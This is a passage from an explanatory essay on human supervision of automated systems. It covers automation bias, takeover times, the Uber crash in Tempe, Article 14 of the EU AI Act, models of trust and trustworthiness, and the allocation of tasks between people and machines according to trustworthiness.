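In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the test more like real supervision by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing the more complex monitoring tasks were less likely to catch the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A plant supervisor may wait months for a failure, so these sessions probably make monitoring look easier than it is. But the volunteers also had little experience and nothing at stake. Experience does help. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with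 about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups became complacent.

### Understanding what the machine has got wrong

A person in the loop has less need to notice when to act, because the machine prompts them for approval. But their approval is useful only if they form an independent judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, can prevent this.

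Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, whose work resembles inspecting castings for cracks. The radiologists classified breast scans, aided by suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions incorrect.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
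|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done without any. But they are worrying for anyone who relies on human approval to catch the software's mistakes. Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced group looked as competent as the others when the suggestion was right, so a manager who checked only the overall results might never learn which inspectors were simply agreeing with the machine.

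People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility. In a simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle rather than shutting it down.

### Having time to act

Drivers of automated cars took an average of about 2.7 seconds to resume control across 129 studies that Bo Zhang and colleagues combined in 2019. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover, and when the warning was a sound or vibration rather than only a light. They were slower when holding a phone or looking at another task.

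An average takeover time can mislead designers, who have to provide for slow drivers too. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control without any urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In 25.7 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels more than half a kilometre. Some drivers were probably in no hurry, but the times show how long people may need if a car lets them choose when to take over.

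A person can also take the wheel before understanding the situation. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator study in which the automation failed "silently", without a warning. On one drive, participants watched the road and read roadside signs, and on the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control, left their lane significantly more often, and moved their eyes more erratically, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

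Industrial supervisors often have more time to take over. Merat and Louw point out that designers first allocated functions to machines in settings such as factory floors, where people could start and stop tasks and a delayed handover did no harm. A packing line can stop until its operator is ready, but stopping is impossible for an aircraft in flight and may be dangerous for a train in a tunnel.

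Bainbridge sensibly inferred from this difference that a process should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. A person may have time to work out what is happening when a failure develops over several minutes, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build a process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

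### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Software was driving the car, but Uber required its operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

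| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
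| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It also discarded the record of her movement whenever it reclassified her, so it could not predict where she was going.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The design relied on the operator to handle such an emergency.

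An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, as the investigators also concluded. When the car was 3.9 seconds from impact, it was 74 metres away and moving at about 20 metres per second. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have covered 30 metres before braking and, at the deceleration that police calculated for that car and road, another 22 while stopping. An operator who waited for the alert had only 0.2 seconds and less than four metres in which to respond.

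The system was therefore safe only if someone with almost nothing to do paid constant attention. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. According to KPBS (2019), police had determined that she was watching an episode of *The Voice*, a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it.

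The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, Streetsblog USA reported.

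A better design might have alerted the operator or left the Volvo's own emergency braking system on. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to a clear request. Uber's design turned off the Volvo's braking system whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a simple automatic brake still looks like a better fallback for such an emergency than a person.

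Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The following year they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A later section covers whether blame should fall on the operator in such a case.

### The "magic human"

Uber's design fits a criticism that Trentesaux and Millot (2016) make of intelligent manufacturing systems in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the “Magic Human”*. They argue that technology-focused designers deliberately ignore the operator while everything is working, then assume that the operator has "magic capabilities" to fix difficult situations. But the operator lacks the information needed to make the right decision.

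In a hypothetical factory, software has scheduled orders for weeks when a key machine breaks down. The software cannot find a workable schedule, so it passes the problem and a list of 200 unfinished orders to a supervisor. The supervisor does not know which orders the software delayed on purpose, which customers agreed to wait, or which parts are already in the wrong place. A supervisor needs this information to serve as a fallback, but a designer might overlook that when assigning the role.

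Trentesaux and Millot want designers to define the operator's role early, based on what people can and cannot do, and to vary the level of automation with the situation. In the factory, the supervisor might approve the order of urgent jobs every morning. That would take some time each day, but the supervisor would already understand the schedule when the machine broke down.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos are more sceptical of handing control to people in critical situations. They think it is inefficient and acceptable "maybe only as a transitional aspect", because people may react badly, have too little time or misjudge the situation. They do not want to leave everything to computers either, since they expect that to be inefficient too. They favour cooperation between people and machines but leave the details to future work.

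The evidence on takeovers supports their doubts about sudden handovers. It is less clear that handovers are only transitional, because that assumes machines will become good enough at handling the unexpected. Until then, a machine that cannot handle a crisis has to hand control to a person or use a default response, which may also be wrong.

### What people still catch

Defenders of human supervision reply that people can deal with situations nobody designed for. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false data to the flight computers, which twice pitched the nose down. The software had a filter for false readings, but its designers had not foreseen this pattern of them. The crew regained control, coped with a stream of false warnings, and landed at a nearby airfield. More than a hundred people were injured, but everyone survived.

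Uber's records include an incident before the Tempe crash in which an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took control and steered away, and the car hit a parked vehicle, which was probably better than hitting the oncoming one.

Accident reports also make supervisors look worse than they are, because investigators examine the case in which an operator looked away but not the many in which an operator braked in time. A company could correct for this by recording every takeover and simulating what the machine would have done without it. Some takeovers would turn out to have prevented an accident, while others would turn out to have been unnecessary or to have made things worse.

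This reply is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not justify every way of involving them. The Qantas pilots were trained, at the controls, and high enough to have some time to recover. Bainbridge likewise concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. A supervisor may well be the best person to notice that a fleet of guided vehicles is gradually blocking the fire exits, but can do little about one vehicle that is about to hit someone within a second.

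### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include some safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. Separate legislation covers cars and trains, so the requirement would not apply directly to the Tempe car or a driverless train.

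Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
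- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

People can meet some of these requirements much more easily than others. A stop button on a packing line is useful if someone has a reason to press it. Authority to reject the output is useful to an inspector who has time to examine the part properly. But the experiments suggest that people are bad at monitoring for rare anomalies. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection if pilots can sincerely believe that they would not obey a false alert and then obey it.

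The word "effectively" could still make the article useful. If a supervisor cannot notice a failure in time, a system that relies on the supervisor to notice it cannot be effectively overseen, and its provider should add an alarm or an automatic stop. An assessor could check this by introducing faults in a simulator and counting how many the supervisors caught. Without such a test, a provider could formally comply with the article by supplying a screen, a button and a training course, all of which the Tempe operator had in some form.

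### Design measures

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's term "irony" to the remedies on which human factors engineers rely. These are training, procedures, design and automation, any of which may worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Bainbridge had already given the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

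Zhang and colleagues' comparison of many experiments shows that warnings before a handover help, especially if drivers can hear or feel them. However, a machine can give a warning only if it detects its own difficulty. The Uber software, for example, reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that they monitor unusual movements in the process as well as its final output. A cooling system could, for instance, raise an alarm when its pump works unusually hard, even if the temperature is still normal.

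Practising manual control also helps people monitor automation. In another experiment on the engine gauges, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers take over the task for ten minutes partway through. Afterwards, these volunteers caught more of the automation's failures than those whose task stayed automated throughout. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies.

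A machine can also monitor the person. The Tempe car had a camera on the operator, and on an earlier lap of the route it recorded her looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Software that sounded a warning after three seconds would have interrupted that glance and many others. But keeping people's eyes on the road may not be enough. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders to keep watching. After half an hour, the car approached an obstacle it would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at it, many of them because they expected the car to deal with it.

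Uber responded to the crash in part by going back to two operators per car. A second person might discourage the first from watching television. But in aviation experiments, crews of two were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automated system had missed.

There is less evidence of this kind from factories. Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues tested an assistance system that helps operators cooperate with self-organising production software, and reported advantages for their approach (*Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles*). The operator's role in such a system is closer to the morning approval of urgent jobs than to responding to an alarm, because the operator takes part in the work before anything goes wrong.

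Monitoring people also raises the question of when they should be allowed to take control. Merat and Louw ask whether a car that is working properly should hand over control to an impaired driver who requests it. They suggest that people should have less authority to take over after the machine has been in control for a long time. That seems reasonable for a driver who has fallen asleep, but it would also limit the person's power to overrule the machine, which was the reason for having a human supervisor.

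## Trust and trustworthiness

An operator who stops watching a machine has usually come to trust it, and whether that is a mistake depends on the machine. Trust is one party's willingness to rely on another for a task when failure would cost it something. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make such reliance justified, whether or not anyone actually relies on the party that has them. A worker's trust can therefore be high when a machine's trustworthiness is low, and the reverse. Take a cobot that hands heavy castings to a worker:

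| | The worker trusts it | The worker does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The cobot is trustworthy | Takes each casting and gets on with the job | Lifts castings by hand and risks a strained back for nothing |
| The cobot is untrustworthy | Stands where a casting may fall | Keeps clear and asks for a repair |

Suppose the cobot's gripper drops one casting in 200 and it hands over 400 a shift, so two fall. The workers know this and keep their feet out of the way, which slows them down. Their manager decides they need to trust the cobot more and gives it a friendly voice and a face on a screen. The workers start to stand closer. Two castings still fall every shift, but now they may land on somebody's foot. The manager has raised trust and made the job more dangerous. Repairing the gripper would have been better, even if the workers took months to trust the repair.

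Designers who measure only trust could easily increase it without making a system more trustworthy. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes 2,430 simulated runs that varied a robot's reliability, its transparency, and how often it communicated and collaborated. Reliability accounted for about 17% of the variation in trust, and frequency of communication for about 13%. Those two factors did not interact significantly, so frequent messages raised trust about as much for a robot with 40% reliability as for one with 90%. The people were simulated too, so these figures partly reflect the model's assumptions about how trust grows.

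### What makes a party trustworthy

The most widely used account of trustworthiness comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that it will do something important to the person who trusts it. This applies whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. They identify three factors that make someone seem trustworthy:

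- Ability is the skill to do what is needed in a particular domain.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

An electrician repairing a machine relies on a colleague to keep the power off. The colleague needs the ability to isolate the right circuit and enough benevolence to care about the electrician's safety. Integrity helps the colleague keep the power off when a supervisor in a hurry wants it back on.

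Mayer and colleagues argue that trust requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they will not risk bringing the news. Mayer and colleagues also include a person's general propensity to trust, which affects how much that person trusts a stranger before knowing anything about them.

*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) offers some field evidence for the three factors. In this 14-month study of a company's employees, a more acceptable appraisal system raised trust in top management, and the three factors helped to explain how. But the study measured how trustworthy the managers seemed to employees. The 1995 definition of benevolence also refers to what the other party "is believed to want", so a swindler who seems kind could score well. Anyone who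 uses the three factors to judge actual trustworthiness has to drop "is believed to" from that definition.

A gripper has no wishes or principles, so engineers cannot judge its benevolence or integrity as they would a person's. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, uses performance, process and purpose instead. Performance is what the automation does and how well, and corresponds to ability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and replaces integrity. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that, and replaces benevolence.

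The cobot's drop rate measures its performance. Its process includes how it estimates its grip, which it may do from the current in its motor, a reading that oil on a casting can make misleading. If its designers intended it for castings of up to 10 kilograms and the factory gives it 15-kilogram castings, the factory is using it outside its intended purpose. A worker who knew only the drop rate would not know to be careful with oily or heavy castings.

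### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the trustworthiness of the party trusted. Too much trust can lead to over-reliance and too little to under-reliance, and Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship eventually ran aground. As an example of under-reliance, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

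Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A worker may trust a collaborative robot but lift a single casting by hand because starting the machine takes longer. Another may distrust the robot but use it because the manager forbids lifting by hand. Judging trust by usage figures alone would underestimate the first worker's trust and overestimate the second's.

Trust can also match a machine's average performance but be badly calibrated for the task at hand. Suppose the cobot holds 99.9% of dry castings but only 95% of oily ones. A worker who expects it to drop about one casting in 200 may be right on average over a shift, but trusts it too little with dry castings and too much with oily ones. Lee and See use "specificity" for how far trust distinguishes between a machine's functions or between one time and another, and "resolution" for how well it distinguishes levels of capability.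 If a repair cuts the drop rate by 90% and the worker's trust hardly changes, that trust has poor resolution.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as corresponding exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. This is a good ideal, but it is hard to tell when anyone has reached it, because there is no obvious way to convert between a trust score of 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire and an engineer's reliability figure of 99.5%. The right amount of reliance also depends on the consequences of failure. A system that drops one item in 200 may be acceptable for handling foam packaging but not for handling castings.

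Trust can also be well calibrated in a bad workplace. Workers who keep their feet clear of a cobot with a faulty gripper trust it no more than they should, but their employer still has a duty to provide a better gripper.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers and lawyers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, because trust is an attitude towards someone who could betray us and whom we could hold to account. A shelf's owner is disappointed if it collapses, but can feel betrayed and demand an explanation if a colleague promises to hold it up and then walks away. On this view, a collaborative robot is more like the shelf than the colleague.

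In *Trustworthy humans and machines*, Degli-Esposti and Arroyo quote the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will", but a cobot has no will. In *Trustworthy AI*, which is about automated decisions in public administration, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen argue that trust relies on a specific relationship between humans that has no strict equivalent between a human and a machine. Even the definition by Mayer and colleagues applies only to a party that the person "perceived to act and react with volition". A worker who thinks the cobot means well would meet that condition, but the worker's belief would be false.

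The objection reflects a practical worry that if a company calls its machine trustworthy, workers may stop asking whether the company is. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo therefore use "dependability" for a machine's technical properties. In their view, it is the people who design and operate machines on behalf of those who depend on them who must be trustworthy.

One reply is to use "trust" more narrowly. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, treat trust as a relation between two parties and a task. In this sense, a worker who trusts the cobot to hold castings of up to 10 kilograms is only willing to rely on it for that task. They call a machine's assessment of a person "artificial trust", and accept that it differs from trust as people experience it. This reply seems good enough for engineering, since people already talk of trusting a rope without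 supposing that it has made a promise.

But the narrow sense of trustworthiness, reliability at a task, leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask whether they can trust something. In this sense, a cobot that never drops a casting is trustworthy for lifting even if the company bought it mainly to time workers' breaks. Workers can predict how it will lift without trusting the company's reasons for using it. The narrow sense also doesn't identify anyone an injured worker can ask for an explanation.

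We also learn little from it about situations outside the task. A good colleague would put down a casting to help someone whose sleeve was caught in a machine, even though the job description didn't mention it. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo think the competence, integrity and benevolence of the people in charge matter most when such unexpected risks arise.

The best solution is probably to apply the narrow sense of trustworthiness to the machine and the fuller sense to the people responsible for it. A worker could then consistently trust the cobot to lift things without considering the company that installed it trustworthy.

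### Assessing a machine

The most obvious evidence of a machine's trustworthiness is its record of failures. Suppose that a cobot has made *n* handovers without a drop, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of a drop. The probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 handovers without a drop, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the drop rate is below about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million handovers without a drop, which would take almost seven years at 400 a shift and three shifts a day.

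Failure records are therefore good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare and serious ones. For these, engineers need assurance evidence, meaning the tests, proofs and analyses they collect before the machine goes to work. *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (Sarathy, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with examples from an autonomous aircraft. Engineers state formally what the whole system must guarantee, translate this into specifications for its parts, and verify the parts by conventional means. For the cobot, "do not drop a casting on anyone" might become a minimum grip force and a brake that holds when the power fails, both of which an inspector can test. However, if nobody thought of oil when translating the requirement, a cobot could pass every test and still drop an oily casting.

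De Florio and Primiero (2015), in *A framework for trustworthiness assessment based on fidelity*, propose measuring how closely a system's internal picture matches the reality it represents. The function Φ maps physical facts to the system's representations of them. Fidelity is perfect if Φ(r₁ + r₂) = Φ(r₁) · Φ(r₂), where + combines two facts in the world and · combines their representations. For example, if a guided vehicle moves two metres and then three, its records of the two moves should add up to its record of a five-metre move. Real systems have an error, Δ(t), that changes over time, and fidelity falls as this error grows.

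Some drift stays within fixed or statistical limits, and some grows without limit. A worn wheel causes the second kind in a vehicle that estimates its position by counting wheel turns. If the wheel is 1% too small, then after 500 recorded metres the vehicle is five metres short of where its software places it. The error keeps growing until something corrects it, such as a marker on the floor.

De Florio and Primiero also give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients dangerous overdoses. When an operator typed very fast, the quantities on the screen could differ from those in the machine's memory. This mismatch contributed to some of the accidents.

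They calculate fidelity separately for the machine and its user, in each case as the inverse of the drift. For the user, the software compares current behaviour with the pattern expected of a trustworthy operator. A gradual departure may be a sign of fatigue or stress, and a sudden one may mean that an intruder has taken over the account. The two values together determine what the system does:

| Machine's fidelity | User's fidelity | State of the system | Response |
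|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Trustworthy | Carry on |
| Low | Medium to high | Unstable | Reconfigure |
| Medium to high | Low | Unsafe | Raise an alarm |
| Low | Low | Untrustworthy | Treat conditions as inadvisable or below safety |

Measuring drift can give a warning before anything has failed. But the software that measures it needs an independent source of information about the world. A vehicle cannot detect a worn wheel by counting that wheel's turns, for example. Sometimes an inconsistency in the software's own output might be enough. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, which a monitor could have detected without another sensor.

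High fidelity also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a vehicle could have an exact picture of a person and still run them over. A new employee or a user with an injured hand might depart from the expected pattern without being less trustworthy. The evidence so far is also thin, since the prototype monitored a computer's processor load, a video player and a user's typing, and its designers called it a toy example.

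### Why learning weakens the record

A clean record is evidence about the future only if the machine and its surroundings stay much the same, but learning often changes the machine. If engineers retrain the cobot's software every month, each version makes only about 36,000 handovers. Even a month without a drop could then show only that the drop rate was below about one in 12,000. Earlier versions provide some evidence too, but nobody can be sure how much, because retraining that improves the grip on oily castings may worsen it on dry ones.

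Freezing the software solves only part of the problem. Engineers know roughly how a spring or a brake wears out, so they know which conditions to test, but a learned component may work on thousands of castings and then fail on one with an unusual shadow, for reasons nobody anticipated. Sarathy and colleagues observe that people can learn what such a system can do by watching it, but not limitations that the training data did not make obvious.

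Past records still have some value here. Engineers could repeat old tests on each new version. They could also keep a safety filter outside the part that learns and leave it unchanged, so that the filter's record remains good evidence.

### When the machine assesses the person

A machine that works with people may also have to predict what they will do. If a cobot needs someone to hold the other end of a beam, its software has to estimate whether that person can and will do it. The person's trustworthiness may depend on how well the cobot has been working.

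Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, tested this with two groups of 27 people. Each participant played two rounds of a computer game in which they and a virtual robot moved 25 boxes out of a house against the clock. Either could carry a light box alone, but a heavy box needed both. A participant could carry a medium box alone, but only at a thirtieth of the usual speed. In the second round, one group's robot was programmed to fail by breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and going for three out of order.

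The researchers measured trustworthiness by asking participants how far the robot could have relied on them, and by recording how they behaved.

| Average | Working robot, round 1 | Working robot, round 2 | Failing robot, round 1 | Failing robot, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Self-rated trustworthiness | 48 | 59 | 46 | 31 |
| Seconds to respond to the robot's call for help | 12 | 7 | 15 | 30 |

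The effect on trust was large. The effects on self-rated trustworthiness and response time were small but statistically significant (p = 0.04 for each). There was no significant effect on the other behavioural measures: how often participants asked for help, how often they carried boxes with the robot rather than alone, and how many boxes they broke.

This is moderate evidence that people become less helpful to a machine that fails, and weaker evidence that they do so because they trust it less. Trust and self-rated trustworthiness were correlated (r = 0.49), but the robot's failures could have lowered both separately, and the researchers present the causal link as speculation. Most participants were under 30, none risked more than a low score, and real robots seldom fail so badly so suddenly.

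The slower participants also may not have become less trustworthy. Under time pressure, someone who ignored a robot that kept breaking boxes and carried the light ones alone may have been acting in the team's interest. They were less trustworthy only in that the robot could rely on them less. A system that recorded this as a fault in the person would penalize them for matching their trust to the robot's performance.

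The result still matters for safety. Suppose that a robot fails in one task in 100 and that its fallback operator misses one failure in ten. If the operator's misses were independent of the robot's failures, both would fail in one task in 1,000. But if a run of failures makes the operator miss twice as often, both would fail in one task in 500. Engineers who measured the operator's performance only while the robot was working well would not detect this increase.

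In a 2024 experiment by Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 54 people collected supermarket products with artificial agents in a computer game. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity seemed to affect the participants' trustworthiness, but their strategies and their weighing of costs and benefits mattered more. Someone who won't cross a warehouse to help a robot may be benevolent but think the walk isn't worth the effort.

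*How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a machine reveals its assessment of a human teammate. In a simulated rescue mission, 120 people worked with a robot whose software scored their competence and willingness at each task. The scores started at zero and changed by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on what the person did. Some participants saw explanations of the scores, some saw only a bar chart, and a baseline group saw neither.

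Participants who received explanations were more satisfied and trusted the robot more, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the baseline. The bar chart alone made no significant difference to trust or satisfaction. But the experiment did not test whether the robot deserved the extra trust, so the explanations may have had the same effect as the friendly voice on the cobot. The scores were also mostly high, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people react when a machine distrusts them. Most participants had a background in computer science, and each played only one ten-minute mission.

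Such an assessment can go wrong because participants made their reports by pressing buttons, and the software could not distinguish a lie from a slip of the finger. If a participant reported a badly injured victim who was not there, the robot replied, "Since you lied about finding a critical victim", and announced that its trust had dropped significantly. The software then lowered the participant's scores for both competence and willingness by 0.4. This is annoying in a game, but a worker with such a score on file would want a way to challenge it.

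In her doctoral thesis, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm those people or undermine their autonomy. She suggests that machines could get better information by asking people what they can do and are willing to do. This would be fairer than guessing from their behaviour, but it works only if people can answer honestly, and workers who fear for their jobs have good reason to say they are willing to do anything.

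## Allocating functions by trustworthiness

Engineers who can estimate how reliably people and machines perform a task can assign it to whichever is currently more trustworthy, and reassign it when the evidence changes. Rajaonah and Sarraipa (2018) proposed automating this allocation in *Trustworthiness-Based Automatic Function Allocation in Future Humans-Machines Organizations*. The paper's abstract presents a perspective on future organisations, not a tested system. They saw an advantage in extremely critical events, when an organisation must adapt in real time to threats to safety or security. Their example is condition-based maintenance on railways, which means servicing equipment when measurements show a need rather than at fixed intervals.

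Suppose software reads the sensors on a set of points, the movable rails that steer a train onto another track, and normally decides when to send out a crew. After a flood, the readings may be much less reliable. A track inspector would then make the decision until the sensors were shown to be reliable again.

The 1951 list by Fitts and colleagues compared people in general with machines in general, whereas allocation by trustworthiness compares the particular people and machines available at the time, such as an inspector and a set of sensors. It also has some moral appeal, because it doesn't let people keep dangerous jobs through seniority or give those jobs to machines because they look impressive.

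### A worked example

The cell that inspects gear housings for cracks can serve as an example, using invented numbers. A party's reliability can be estimated simply as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a party with no record starts at 0.5 and a short lucky run never produces a perfect score.

The expected cost of having a machine or a person inspect the next housing is the cost of the inspection plus the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. In this example, a failure costs 100, a machine inspection costs 2, and a human inspection costs 8.

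| Light | Party | Record | Estimated reliability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machine | 96 of 100 | 0.951 | 6.9 |
| Good | Person | 45 of 50 | 0.885 | 19.5 |
| Poor | Machine | 3 of 5 | 0.571 | 44.9 |
| Poor | Person | 45 of 50 | 0.885 | 19.5 |

The machine therefore inspects in good light, and the person takes over when a lamp fails. The last row assumes that poor light does not affect the person. That is probably false, but the person's reliability would have to fall below about 63% before the machine became cheaper.

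The weak point is the machine's record in poor light, where three successes in five trials put its reliability anywhere from about 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval). With so few trials, the machine is given the job only if it gets all five right. A machine that is 95% reliable in poor light would make at least one mistake about 23% of the time and be wrongly rejected, while one that is only 70% reliable would get all five right about 17% of the time and be wrongly accepted.

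Engineers could require a minimum number of trials before reassigning a function. For dangerous functions, they could also use a cautious estimate, such as the lower end of the interval. Both remedies favour whichever person or machine already has a long record.

### Matching abilities to tasks

A tally of successes is no help with a task that nobody has done before. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*, suggested a way round this, which is to describe tasks and parties in the same terms. A sorting task might require 0.3 of the ability to handle objects and 0.5 of the ability to classify them, on scales from 0 to 1. The software holds a belief about each party's abilities, consisting of a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u for each one. If the task requires q of an ability, the software's trust in the party on that ability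 is:

- 1 if q is at or below ℓ
- 0 if q is at or above u
- (u − q) / (u − ℓ) if q lies between them.

Multiplying these values gives τ, the estimated probability that the party will succeed at the whole task. Ali and colleagues call this probability trust, though it is closer to an estimate of trustworthiness. The software then calculates an expected reward for each party:

expected reward = τ(r − c) + (1 − τ)(f − c)

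Here r is the reward for success, f is the (negative) reward for failure, and c is the cost of using that party. The task goes to the party with the higher expected reward. Afterwards, the software compares the party's actual share of successes with the trust it calculated, and adjusts the bounds to bring the two closer. A success tends to raise the lower bound, and a failure tends to reduce the upper one.

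*Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) tested the method in a simulation with one person and one robot. The person's two abilities were set at 0.55 and 0.75, and the robot's at 0.7 and 0.4. The researchers ran 500 tasks ten times and compared their method with random allocation and with an earlier method by Tsarouchi and colleagues, which gives each task to the cheapest party capable of it and discards any task that neither can do. The table gives median results.

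| What the allocator knew of the person | Method | Tasks done successfully | Person's success rate | Robot's success rate | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True abilities | Trust-based | 80% | 96% | 74% | 47% |
| True abilities | Earlier method | 79% | 72% | 83% | 38% |
| Nothing | Random | 66% | 74% | 58% | 10% |
| Nothing at first | Trust-based | 77% | 95% | 72% | 41% |
| Abilities overrated by 0.1 | Earlier method | 79% | 67% | 88% | 38% |

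The trust-based method learned quickly. For each ability, the combined distance of the two bounds from the person's true ability started at 1, then fell to about 0.25 after the person had done ten tasks and about 0.1 after 40.

The trust-based method's advantage over the earlier method is less convincing. When the allocator was given the person's abilities, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many tasks succeeded. When it had to learn them, the trust-based method completed slightly fewer tasks than the earlier method did when the person's abilities were overrated, although it did better than the earlier method when they were underrated. It earned a higher reward partly because the researchers counted each discarded task as a failure by the person or the robot, chosen at random, and deducted that party's cost from the reward even though neither had attempted the task. Without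 this deduction, the gap in reward might have closed.

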